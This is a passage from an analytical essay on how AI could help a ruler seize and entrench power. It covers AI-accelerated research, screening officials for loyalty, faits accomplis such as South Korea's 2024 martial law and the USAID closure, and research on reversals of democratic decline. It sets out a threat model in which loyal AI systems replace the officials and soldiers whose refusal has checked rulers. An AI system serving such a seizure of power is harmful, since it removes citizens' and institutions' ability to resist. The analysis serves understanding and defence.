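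The same investigation offers a rough illustration of Amdahl's law. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

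By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Anthropic found that human review became a new bottleneck because people could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it. Employees also came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue. A government ministry with old databases and no AI experts would probably face more obstacles than Anthropic did.

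Faster AI research affects a ruler's timetable mainly by bringing more capable systems sooner. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. It also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

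METR's figure for the acceleration is higher than the estimate of 1.7 times that Anthropic had published earlier, because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. People outside a leading AI company may therefore underestimate what its executives, or a government working with them, can already do.

### What could slow a ruler who relies on AI

AI's mistakes matter most when it is used to judge loyalty. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 100,000 officials would join a plot against the president, and her software correctly classifies 95% of both the plotters and the loyal officials. It would flag 950 plotters and 4,950 loyal officials, and miss 50 plotters. A trusted aide who spent an hour checking each flagged file would need more than three years. The president could instead dismiss all 5,900 people, which becomes more attractive once AI can do their work cheaply. Dismissing loyal officials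 would then do her less harm, but the 50 plotters she missed would still be a threat.

An AI company could refuse to sell to a government that looks likely to seize power, or sell it systems that refuse to help it do so. Davidson thinks it would be hard to design systems that refuse to help with surveillance, because a surveillance state consists of many narrow tasks that look harmless by themselves. He also expects other suppliers, including Chinese ones, to sell to autocracies eventually. A refusal would work best before the ruler had a copy of the system running on her own computers.

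A leader's own officials might sabotage the AI systems she uses to consolidate power. Those who buy and configure the systems are in the best position to do so, and some would be setting up the software that was about to take their jobs. Automation could also make sabotage more effective. If one AI system runs every ministry, a single hidden flaw could stop them all within hours, whereas saboteurs in a human civil service would have to recruit people office by office.

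If a ruler's rivals have equally good AI, she gains little from better planning, because they can anticipate her moves and prepare their own. But she can let her AI act with the government's authority, while theirs can only analyse and advise. Davidson points out that if a government automates an agency or an army, its opponents can't install their own AI in the government's robots or give their software the legal power to issue permits.

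### Whether defenders can speed up as much

Opponents, like the ruler, can use AI to speed up desk work, such as reading a thousand-page decree overnight, drafting a legal challenge and finding out which other groups would support the challenge. But they gain less overall than the ruler if more of their work consists of hearings, votes and persuading frightened people to act together, which AI speeds up less.

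Two sides with identical AI can gain very different amounts from it if desk work makes up different shares of their tasks. Suppose that opponents need nine months to stop the ruler in the example, and that desk work takes up 30% of that time, compared with 60% of hers. Without AI, they finish nine months before her. If both sides have AI that does desk work 20 times faster, she needs 7.7 months and they need 6.4, so their lead shrinks to about 40 days. If desk work also made up 60% of their task, they would need 3.9 months and finish almost four months before her.

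Defenders, like a ruler, can do some of their desk work in advance. Drafting a petition before the first illegal decree saves them a few days, but they may still wait months for a judge to hear it.

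## Acting before courts, legislatures and allies can respond

A fait accompli is a change completed before opponents can respond or have their case heard. Even if they are right, they must then accept it or make a greater effort to undo it. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted one in December 2024 and failed by minutes. The Trump administration largely achieved one in 2025 by closing USAID, the US foreign-aid agency, although judges ruled against parts of the closure within weeks.

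### Why undoing costs more than preventing

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterring an adversary from compelling him to reverse something he has already done. Deterrence is easier because the defender can make a threat and wait, leaving the dangerous first move to the adversary. After a fait accompli, the defender has to make that move. To comply, the adversary also has to back down in public, which he may find harder than never having acted.

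Suppose a country holds a border district worth 5 to it and 5 to its neighbour, and a war over the district would cost each of them 10. A garrison costing 1 would keep the neighbour out. Once the neighbour has seized the district, the owner must choose between losing 5 and spending 10 to get it back, and will probably let it go. A neighbour that foresees this will seize the district despite the owner's threats of war.

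In a talk summarised in NSI's *Is Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (2018), the political scientist Daniel Altman argues that states use the fait accompli far more often than brute force or coercion. He counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). The Strategic Studies Institute's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* reports that when Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, but suffered only one casualty.

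A fait accompli can sometimes be reversed. States that lose territory this way do not immediately try to recover it in roughly a third of cases, but most attempts at recovery succeed. That success rate probably overstates the victims' chances, since states are more likely to try when they expect to win. Recovery can also be much deadlier than the original seizure. Argentina took the Falkland Islands in 1982 with hardly any deaths, but about 900 people died in the war in which Britain recovered them.

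The same tactic also works for seizing things other than territory. War on the Rocks gives the example of Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956. A president who replaces the election commission overnight does something similar. A court could have stopped her with one order the day before, but a year later judges would have to remove the new commissioners, reinstate the old ones and decide whether the elections held in between still count.

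In slides for NSI (2018), Altman recommends deterrence and reversal over trying to defend everything, and says tripwires are often the best deterrent. Western troops in West Berlin served as a tripwire during the Cold War. They were too few to hold the city, but an attack on them would have drawn their governments into a war. Altman warns that placing a tripwire can provoke an adversary.

### Coups that succeed by appearing to succeed

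Plotters who announce that the army supports them, the bluff described earlier, present a fait accompli that becomes real once enough soldiers believe it. Singh's *Seizing power* bases its account of such bluffs on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. He rejects the common views of coups as battles or as violent elections, as a War on the Rocks review explains.

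Suppose that an officer would lose *F* by joining a coup that fails and *S* by opposing one that succeeds. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, joining is safer when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *S*)

If the two losses are equal, he joins when *p* is above one half. If every officer puts *p* at 40%, nobody joins and the coup fails. Suppose a broadcast then raises *p* to 60% for all of them. Everybody joins and the coup succeeds, although no officer has changed his mind about the government.

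Singh calls this "making a fact", roughly a translation of fait accompli. According to Australian Outlook, he found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A general can summon other commanders and make claims that they will believe. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* adds that the argument relies on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A broadcast works better than private messages because each officer who hears it also knows what his colleagues have just heard.

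A president attempting a self-coup starts with an advantage, because officers normally expect one another to obey her. But explaining obedience by these expectations gives little weight to whether officers think an order is lawful. In South Korea, some soldiers stalled before it was clear who would win.

### The race in Seoul on 3–4 December 2024

Opponents can reverse a seizure if

time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce < time to complete

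The left-hand side is the reaction lag, which a ruler can lengthen by preparing in secret or arresting legislators. Opponents can lengthen the right-hand side by obstructing the ruler.

Yoon, a conservative facing an opposition majority in the National Assembly, declared martial law on television late at night.

| Time | Since the declaration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27 | 0 h 00 min | Yoon declares martial law. |
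| 00:12 | 1 h 45 min | Troops try to enter the Assembly by the back door. |
| 00:36 | 2 h 09 min | Troops break windows and get in. |
| 00:48 | 2 h 21 min | The Assembly opens an emergency session. |
| 00:50 | 2 h 23 min | Yoon and his defence minister order commanders to break into the chamber and drag the members out. |
| 01:02 | 2 h 35 min | All 190 members present, out of 300, vote to end martial law. |
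| 01:11 | 2 h 44 min | Troops begin to withdraw. |
| 04:26 | 5 h 59 min | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law. |
| 04:30 | 6 h 03 min | The cabinet approves the lifting. |

South Korea's National Assembly knew about martial law immediately because President Yoon announced it himself, and members voted to lift it 2 hours and 35 minutes later. It is less certain how long Yoon needed to stop the vote, but soldiers were inside the building for 26 minutes before it took place. If they had removed 40 of the 190 members present, the Assembly would have fallen short of the 151 votes it needed.

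The constitution made a quick decision possible because a majority of the Assembly's members can, without a court's approval, require the president to lift martial law. But as Won (2025) points out in *Testing Democratic Resilience*, the president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. She thinks the difference in 2024 was that citizens, soldiers, police and officials would not go along, and that many who carried out the orders did so half-heartedly.

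South Korea's Constitutional Court attributed the National Assembly's prompt vote against martial law in 2024 to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police did their duty (*Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, published in English by Asia Business Daily). Police had sealed off the Assembly, and some members climbed fences to get in. Citizens stood in front of armoured vehicles. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* argues that without this delay, troops might have arrested the lawmakers before they could vote. Some soldiers sent to seize an election commission building stopped at rest areas, and others ate noodles at a convenience store. Units that obeyed every order at once, as automated ones might, would have given the Assembly much less time.

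Good Authority reports that 18 of the 108 lawmakers in Yoon's own party came to vote against martial law. Haggard (2025), in *Rethinking South Korea's Failed Martial Law Declaration*, considers doubts within the party and the military important, along with the peacefulness of the protests.

Singh's theory helps explain why troops began leaving nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon gave in. Although the vote had no physical force behind it, it let every commander see that the president was losing and that the other commanders could see it too.

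The opposition had less warning than the table suggests. A special counsel concluded that Yoon began planning as early as October 2023, fourteen months before he acted. Courts have also found that he approved drone flights into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. If North Korea had retaliated, members of the Assembly might have found it much harder to vote against him.

### Removal took months and punishment is taking years

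The Assembly needed 200 votes to impeach Yoon. Its first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away. The second succeeded a week later by 204 to 85. The Constitutional Court removed him 111 days later, on 4 April 2025. The wait was fairly safe because South Korean law suspends a president's powers as soon as the Assembly impeaches him.

Criminal cases have moved more slowly. In January 2025 Yoon's guards blocked investigators' first attempt to arrest him. The first final judgment came on 9 July 2026, 583 days after the declaration, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. His offences included bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial-law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest.

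A district court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the court will rule on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, another appeal bench cut his separate sentence for the drone flights into North Korea from 30 years to 23, after adopting a narrower definition of the crime of benefiting the enemy (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

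The Supreme Court has also ruled against prosecutors. In November 2026 it confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge. A week earlier it had overturned the conviction of his prime minister, Han Duck-soo, for aiding the power grab. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the justices found, by nine votes to three, that prosecutors had not proved Han's intent, and sent the case back to the lower court. They did not overturn findings against him on other charges, including lying under oath.

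### Peru, Guatemala and the Soviet Union

Pedro Castillo, the president of Peru, announced shortly before noon on 7 December 2022 that he was dissolving Congress, which was due to debate his removal that afternoon. He did not have the means to enforce the dissolution. The armed forces and police declared that they would not support him. Nobody came to close Congress, so it kept sitting and voted him out about two hours after his speech. Police arrested him the same day.

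Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court on 25 May 1993. The Constitutional Court declared his decree void the same day, but he stayed in office for another week. In that time the electoral tribunal refused to organise the elections he wanted, the United States threatened the country's trade benefits, and business leaders turned against him. He left on 1 June, after the army withdrew its support. A faster ruling would hardly have removed him sooner, because nearly all the delay came in enforcing it.

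In August 1991, a group that included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to seize power in Moscow. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital, but they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin denounced them from the top of a tank, and the state television news showed it. After that, commanders could no longer assume that the coup had won. They hesitated to attack the Russian parliament, and the defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, two days after the plotters announced their takeover. The Soviet Union broke up four months later, so defeating the coup did not restore the old order.

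These four attempts all failed, but more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders have succeeded. The four are useful as examples of a fast response, but they cannot be used to estimate how often one will occur.

### The closure of USAID

Officials finished most of the work of closing USAID while judges were still deciding whether the closure was legal. This was an elected government's attempt to abolish an agency, not a coup, and voters could still remove that government.

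| Date in 2025 | Day | What the administration did | What judges did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 0 | President Trump orders a 90-day pause in foreign aid. | |
| 24 January | 4 | The State Department tells most existing projects to stop work. | |
| 3–4 February | 14–15 | Officials close the headquarters and announce leave for nearly all staff. | |
| 7 February | 18 | | Judge Carl Nichols temporarily blocks the leave plan. He lifts the block two weeks later. |
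| 13 February | 24 | | Judge Amir Ali orders an end to the blanket freeze. |
| 26 February | 37 | The government reports that it is ending about 5,800 of USAID's awards. | |
| 5 March | 44 | | The Supreme Court declines, by 5 to 4, to block an order to pay for finished work. |
| 10 March | 49 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio says that he has cancelled 83% of programmes. | Ali orders payment for work done before 13 February, but does not revive the cancelled contracts. |
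| 18 March | 57 | | Judge Theodore Chuang finds that the dismantling probably violated the constitution. An appeal court suspends his order ten days later. |
| 1 July | 162 | The State Department takes over what remains. | |

Judges responded quickly by their usual standards; Nichols ruled the day after unions sued. But Ali's order of 13 February addressed a blanket freeze, and the administration then cancelled the awards one by one, saying its contracts allowed this. The order therefore no longer covered much of what was happening.

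Courts could most easily restore payments for completed work, and they could also order officials to reopen email accounts. They could not easily reassemble a staff who had found other jobs, or resume clinical trials whose participants had gone home. Some of the money also had a spending deadline, and on 26 September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion, four days before the government's authority to spend it ran out.

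The administration argued that the president has broad authority over foreign affairs and may direct the executive branch, and that much of USAID's spending did not serve the national interest. It also argued that contractors and employees had sued in the wrong courts, because other tribunals handle contract and employment disputes. Its opponents replied that Congress had established USAID by law and only Congress could abolish it. Higher courts accepted several of the administration's arguments about who could sue and where, so most of their rulings did not settle whether the administration could lawfully close the agency.

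A later Congress could create a new aid agency, although it would have to recruit the staff and rebuild the local networks again.

### Which delays could shrink

Some legal delays are minimums that judges cannot shorten much without a change in the law, such as the notice and preparation time a party may be entitled to. Others are maximums, and a court can finish sooner. South Korea's Constitutional Court may take up to 180 days to decide an impeachment, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*, but it can move faster if it prioritizes the case, as it did with Yoon's. Appeals add both kinds of delay. In US federal civil cases, for example, the government normally has 60 days to file one.

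Emergency sittings let a legislature decide sooner, provided that the ruler does not control them. Britain's House of Commons returns early from a recess only if ministers ask for it, so ministers who were seizing power could delay its response by not asking. A legislature could arrange in advance to meet somewhere else or vote remotely, so that soldiers could not stop it by occupying one building. But with remote voting, a ruler could cut the connection or dispute the count.

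An automatic stay freezes a change as soon as someone challenges it, which gives judges time to think. American bankruptcy law already does this by halting most debt collection when a debtor files for bankruptcy. If mass dismissals at an agency created by statute took effect only 30 days after their announcement, Judge Ali's order on day 24 of the USAID closure would have come while the staff were still in their jobs.

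Standing orders, which set the response in advance, can cut the time to decide to almost nothing. They are the domestic equivalent of Altman's tripwires. In July 2025 South Korea's legislators changed the martial-law act to bar soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly without the speaker's permission. An officer ordered to break in now knows that the order is illegal and that his colleagues know it too. On Singh's account, this makes him more confident that they will also refuse.

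None of these measures guarantees enforcement, which depends on people with weapons or money. Waiting for enforcement delayed the reversal in Guatemala. Alliances may respond even more slowly because many governments have to agree, as in the European Union.

### The price of a hasty mistake

A fast response can stop a lawful act. Suppose that a judge thinks an act is illegal with probability *p*, that letting an illegal act go ahead would do harm *L*, and that freezing a lawful one would do harm *C*. Freezing does less expected harm when

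*p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*)

A judge deciding whether to freeze a possibly illegal act must weigh the harm of letting an illegal act proceed against the harm of freezing a legal one. If the two harms are equal, the judge should freeze the act only when it is more likely illegal than not. If the illegal act would do ten times as much harm because nobody could undo it, a probability of illegality above about 9% is enough to justify a freeze. The threshold is higher in a genuine emergency, such as an invasion, when even a short freeze could be disastrous.

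Automatic suspension has had drawbacks in South Korea. The Assembly impeached Han, then acting president, on 27 December 2024, which left the country under a second acting president during a crisis until the Constitutional Court reinstated Han 87 days later. The court noted that the Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions under Yoon before he declared martial law, and that several officials had lost their powers while they awaited trial. It said this raised concerns that the opposition was using impeachment as a political weapon. Yoon cited the impeachments as a reason for martial law, though the court rejected that justification. If opponents can trigger a suspension at will, it may therefore help to provoke the seizure of power it is meant to prevent.

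Haste can also cast doubt on a justified decision. Peru's Congress removed Castillo with 101 votes, but his lawyers later argued that skipping the usual waiting period required the votes of 104 of its 130 members. His supporters protested for months, and dozens of people died.

Short time limits reduce these harms. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The judge can act on thin evidence because the order will soon lapse if better evidence does not appear. Prison sentences call for a slower process. It took almost two years for South Korea's highest court to overturn Han's conviction, but Yoon had been out of office for nineteen months by then, so the slow trial had given him no chance to return to power.

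## How often democratic decline has been reversed

South Korea's National Assembly stopped President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law within hours, but most countries that have reversed a decline in democracy took years, usually after democracy had already broken down. Roughly half of the large declines in democracy since 1900 have been followed by a recovery, but few of the recent recoveries have lasted.

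### How researchers identify a U-turn

These figures come from a dataset that Maerz, Edgell and colleagues introduced in *Episodes of regime transformation*. It divides each country's score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index into periods of decline, recovery and stability. In a period of decline, the score must fall by at least 0.01 in a year and 0.10 in total, the same thresholds as in Lührmann and Lindberg's count. The decline ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without another change of 0.01.

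In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) count a decline and the recovery that follows as a U-turn if the recovery also reaches 0.10 and begins no more than five years after the last year of decline. They call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, because most countries hold an election in that time. The recovery should also be a reaction to the decline, as when voters mobilise against the government responsible. They cannot show this for every case, so they rely on the short gap instead.

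Suppose a country's democracy score falls from 0.70 to 0.45 in three years, stays there for two, and then climbs to 0.68 over the next four. This is a U-turn, and the country has regained roughly its old level of democracy because its final score is within 0.10 of the original. Nord and colleagues found 98 U-turns between 1900 and 2022. Of these, 68 ended within 0.10 of the original score, 23 ended at least 0.10 higher, and seven ended at least 0.10 lower.

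Argentina shows how much the count depends on the five-year limit. After a coup in 1966, its score fell from about 0.5 to 0.1, and the recovery began exactly five years after the decline stopped, so the episode counts. The military dictatorship that took power in 1976 also lasted about seven years, but the recovery began six years after the decline stopped, so that episode doesn't count. Argentina had five U-turns between 1930 and 1974. A country that repeatedly loses and regains its democracy adds to the total each time, even though repeated losses are not a sign of resilience.

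### What each percentage counts

Estimates of how often democratic decline is reversed range from 42% to 70%, mainly because they cover different countries and periods. The highest figures include declines that began in autocracies, which can become more repressive and then recover without ever being democratic. Of the 98 U-turns, 54 began in autocracies.

Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg's January 2025 policy brief for the V-Dem Institute covers only the 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023.

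| Declines counted | Period | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished declines | 1900–2022 | 98 of 204 | 48% |
| The same, before the mid-1990s | 1900–1994 | 66 of 158 | 42% |
| The same, since the mid-1990s | 1994–2022 | 32 of 46 | 70% |
| Declines that began in democracies, reversed after a breakdown | 1900–2023 | about 39 of 84 | 46% |
| Democratic breakdowns | 1994–2023 | about 22 of 41 | 54% |

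The two approximate counts are calculated from the percentages. Of the 99 declines, 15 still had no known outcome in 2023, and the 46% probably excludes them. Democracy never broke down in nine of the other 84. Adding those nine to the 39 gives a favourable outcome in about 57% of the 84.

Nord and Lindberg also report that 42% of the declines that began in democracies in the last 30 years ended in a U-turn. This is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. If 22 countries recovered, that is 45% of the 49 declines with a known outcome, or 34% of all 64.

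The journal version of Nord and colleagues' study, published in 2025, extends the data to 2023 and counts 102 U-turns among 198 declines, or 52%. This share is higher than the 46% mainly because it includes autocracies. The number of declines fell from 204 to 198, despite the extra year of data, because V-Dem recalculates its scores for every country and year with each new edition.

The 70% figure probably overstates a country's chances of recovery today. It counts only declines that have ended, so it includes quick recoveries but leaves out slow declines that are still continuing. Forty declines were still under way in 2022. If none of them were reversed, the share reversed since the mid-1990s would be 32 of 86, or 37%.

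Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 large declines since 1994 whose outcome is known. *Why Democracies Survive*, however, finds that democracies usually survive backsliding. Part of the disagreement probably comes from V-Dem's threshold, which excludes declines smaller than 0.10.

### How long a recovery takes

In the average U-turn, democracy declines for 2.9 years, stays at its lowest level for 2.4 and recovers for 3.7. Recovery therefore begins about five years after the decline starts, and democracy returns to its earlier level after about nine. Nord and Lindberg conclude that opponents of the decline should act within one electoral cycle. They add that no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has regained its earlier level after declining for more than ten years.

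This is weaker evidence for a deadline than it seems. As with coups, the weakest rulers may fall first, so early reversals do not prove that the same effort would have succeeded against a stronger ruler. The definition of a U-turn also excludes late recoveries, such as Chile's return to democracy in 1990 after almost 17 years of military rule. The evidence supports acting early, but it doesn't show that a dictatorship becomes irreversible after ten years.

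A country can also make a U-turn without removing its ruler. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes Tunisia as a "technical" U-turn. Its score rose when elections resumed after Kais Saied's self-coup, although most parties boycotted them and Saied stayed in power.

### The case that recent recoveries do not last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examined whether recoveries lasted. They took V-Dem's U-turns in which a country went from democracy to autocracy and back, with 0.5 on the index as the dividing line. A recovery passed their test if the country's score fell by no more than 0.05 in the following five years. About 82% of recoveries before 1994 passed, compared with just over 10% since then. The only countries to pass since 1994 were Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

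The exact failure rate is uncertain. Bianchi and colleagues count 21 recoveries since 1994 and say that 10.5% of them lasted, but that percentage corresponds to two successes out of 19, not 21. They also note that five of the 21 ended in 2022, the last year of their data, too recently to tell whether they would last. Leaving those out gives two successes in 16, a failure rate of 87.5%. Either way, most recoveries did not last, though this finding rests on very few countries.

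To explain the failures, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 30 cases from 1990 to 2022. They found that defeated rulers leave behind repressive laws and loyal judges and officials, which can obstruct a new government for years. In Brazil, the number of military personnel in senior state posts rose by 438 under President Jair Bolsonaro. Removing such appointees lawfully is slow and gives them time to block reforms, but breaking the rules to remove them weakens the law that the new government promised to restore.

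New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. An alliance against an autocrat can include politicians who care about democracy and others who mainly want office, and both can find a weak parliament useful. Foreign governments now put less pressure on new leaders to give up these powers. Many have cut their spending to support democracy abroad, which had exceeded $10 billion a year by 2015, and they fear that criticism will push countries towards China or Russia.

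These explanations are plausible, but the review can't show how much each one matters. Only two recent recoveries passed the test, so there is almost nothing to compare the failures with. To find out, researchers would need to know whether countries that kept their democracies had fewer loyalists in office or less ambitious new leaders.

### How far the two findings conflict

Both findings can be true because a country can remove an autocrat and then lose some of the democracy it regained. Suppose the country whose score recovered to 0.68 falls to 0.62 over the next three years. It fails Bianchi and colleagues' test because it has lost more than 0.05. But it is still a democracy, and V-Dem would not record a new episode of decline because the loss is below 0.10. "Failed to sustain its recovery" therefore includes outcomes ranging from a modest decline to a military coup.

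The starting point also makes failure more likely. Bianchi and colleagues measure each country from its last year of improvement, a high point after which some decline is to be expected. This can't explain the whole result, because the same rule applied before 1994, when most recoveries passed the test. The earlier group included countries freed from wartime occupation, such as the Netherlands, which did not have to repair their democracies while sharing power with the people who had damaged them.

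Together, the two rates suggest that lasting recovery has become rare. If 54% of broken democracies recover and about one in eight of those recoveries holds for five years, about 7% of breakdowns lead to a recovery that lasts that long. The two studies use different dividing lines and cover different periods, so this figure is only illustrative.

The main disagreement is over what the U-turns mean. Nord and Lindberg take them as evidence that autocrats now find it harder to consolidate power. Bianchi and colleagues see volatility, in which neither autocrats nor democrats can keep power for long. Volatility is fairly good news for the prospect of removing a ruler but much worse news for restoring the earlier order, and each new decline gives another leader a chance to entrench himself.

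### What the reversals had in common

Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* summarises research by V-Dem staff on eight recent reversals, in Bolivia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova, North Macedonia, Slovenia, South Korea and Zambia. These reversals shared several features, including limits on the executive, mass mobilisation, an opposition united with civil society, and foreign support. Nord and Lindberg add that election integrity played a part in almost half of all reversals from 2000 to 2023.

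Zambia's democratic decline began under President Michael Sata, who took office in 2011, and continued under his successor, Edgar Lungu. By 2013 V-Dem classed the country as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it held multiparty elections that were not free and fair. Lungu's government jailed the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema on treason charges, but he could still run in 2021. His party had organised quietly to avoid repression, and civil society groups worked to make the count credible. Hichilema won by about 59% to 39%. Lungu first called the election unfair, then conceded.

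Voters removed Lungu ten years after Zambia's decline began, but this secured only a few years of better government. The government of his successor, Hichilema, decriminalised criticism of the president, and Zambia was a democracy again by 2022. Reform then stalled as the economy struggled. The government obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law, and by the end of 2025 V-Dem placed Zambia just below its threshold for democracy.

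In February 2018 the Supreme Court of the Maldives ordered President Abdulla Yameen to free several jailed opponents. He declared a state of emergency, police arrested two of the judges, and the remaining judges withdrew the order. Opposition parties united behind Ibrahim Mohamed Solih, who won the September presidential election with about 58% of the vote. Yameen asked the Supreme Court to annul the result, but this time the judges refused. The recovery ended in 2023, when voters elected Mohamed Muizzu, whose critics accuse him of suppressing dissent and removing senior judges. The country was still a democracy in 2025, but only narrowly.

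Sri Lanka's first recovery failed sooner. Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidency in 2015 to his former health minister, Maithripala Sirisena, who had built a broad coalition and promised to limit presidential power. Rajapaksa's loyalists still filled many of the institutions that Sirisena wanted to reform, and the coalition split. In 2018 Sirisena replaced his prime minister with Rajapaksa. He had to reverse the decision, but Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency the following year. Bianchi and colleagues blame the failure on the remaining loyalists and Sirisena's ambition. Bombings that killed more than 250 people at Easter 2019 also helped Gotabaya, who campaigned on security.

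Sri Lanka later reversed that failure. Protests during an economic crisis drove Gotabaya from the country in 2022, and by 2025 Sri Lanka had the highest democracy score in its history. This suggests that five years after a recovery can still be too early to judge whether it succeeded.

All three countries held elections that the opposition could win, and the opposition worked together in each. Neither condition guarantees success. In Turkey, six opposition parties backed one presidential candidate in 2023 and lost. Protest can also provoke harsher repression, and Nord and Lindberg report that attempts to remove a ruler by irregular means are the most likely to end in democratic breakdown. Studies of successful reversals can identify what helped, but to estimate how much it helped, they must also include similar oppositions that lost.

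### The count at the end of 2025

Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries where democracy was declining at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Ten of the 18 were "U-turns", meaning that they were reversing an earlier decline. Five of these (Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland) reversed it before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored democracy after a breakdown, although Zambia has since slipped back. Democracy also broke down in Benin and has not been restored, while Thailand was an autocracy throughout.

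Of the 44 countries in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline started, and democracy had already broken down in 15 of those. The total has fallen from a peak of 50 in 2021, but a country can also leave the list because its ruler has consolidated power and its score has settled at a low level, as happened in Russia and Turkey. In 20 of the 44 countries, the decline soon followed a period of democratisation, which fits Bianchi and colleagues' account of democratic gains as fragile.

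### What the record can say about AI

Every ruler in these data depended on other people's cooperation. Lungu needed officials to run the election, and he would have needed security forces to keep him in office if he had ignored the result. Yameen could arrest two judges, but he needed the others to annul his defeat. A ruler whose police and administration consisted of singularly loyal AI systems could stay in office after losing an election.

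The 46% reversal rate therefore may not apply to such a ruler. If automation had prevented half of the past reversals, the rate would have been 23%, and if it had prevented nine in ten, less than 5%. Nobody knows the right fraction, because no government has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with AI. Past recoveries also began about five years after the decline, so a ruler who consolidated power in months could block the usual routes to recovery before the next scheduled election.

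Reversal rates have also changed considerably without AI. The share of finished declines that ended in a U-turn rose from 42% before the mid-1990s to 70% afterwards, and Nord and colleagues suggest that superpower support helped Cold War dictators stay in power. If a change in foreign backing can move the rate that far, AI that made a ruler independent of his own army could plausibly lower it by even more. AI could instead raise the rate if it helped oppositions organise and observers detect fraud.

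The reversals in Botswana, Guatemala and Mauritius all began after 2023, when AI tools were already widely available, so elections can still remove governments when such tools exist. But people still counted the votes and commanded the troops in all three countries. The historical rates remain a reasonable starting point for governments like these, but they deserve less weight as a ruler automates the security forces, even if the country's democracy score has not yet changed.

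## Hungary, Poland and the European Union's slow response

Hungarian voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power in April 2026. His party, Fidesz, had won enough seats in 2010 to rewrite the constitution, and it remade most of the institutions that could constrain him in less than two years. The European Union (EU) took more than twelve years to suspend any of Hungary's funds over the rule of law. In Poland, a party with a smaller majority took over the main judicial bodies after 2015 and lost power in 2023. Its successors have found the damage harder to repair because they can't override the president's veto.

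### How Fidesz used its supermajority

Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in 2010. A two-thirds majority in Hungary's single-chamber parliament can change the constitution without a referendum, so the alliance could change it alone.

| Date | In Hungary | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2010 | Parliament lets the governing party nominate constitutional judges alone, and limits the court's review of tax and budget laws. Fidesz picks every member of a new Media Council for nine years. | |
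| April 2011 | The governing parties adopt a new constitution. | |
| December 2011 | Parliament passes a new electoral law. | |
| January 2012 | The constitution takes effect. András Baka, president of the Supreme Court, loses his post, and the retirement age for judges falls from 70 to 62. | The European Commission opens infringement cases. |
| November 2012 | | The EU's Court of Justice rules against the lower retirement age. |
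| September 2018 | Orbán has won his third election in a row. | The European Parliament starts the Article 7 procedure. |
| December 2020 | | The EU adopts a regulation that makes its funds conditional on the rule of law. |
| December 2022 | Orbán has won his fourth. | Governments suspend €6.3 billion. |
| End of 2024 and of 2025 | | About €1 billion expires each time. |

Several of these changes would constrain Orbán's successors more than they constrained him. Constitutional judges now served twelve-year terms, and the heads of other important bodies nine-year terms, so Fidesz's appointees would stay in office after an election defeat. Parliament could regulate some areas, including taxation and family policy, only through "cardinal laws", which need a two-thirds majority. Gizińska (2026) counts around 35 such areas in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*.

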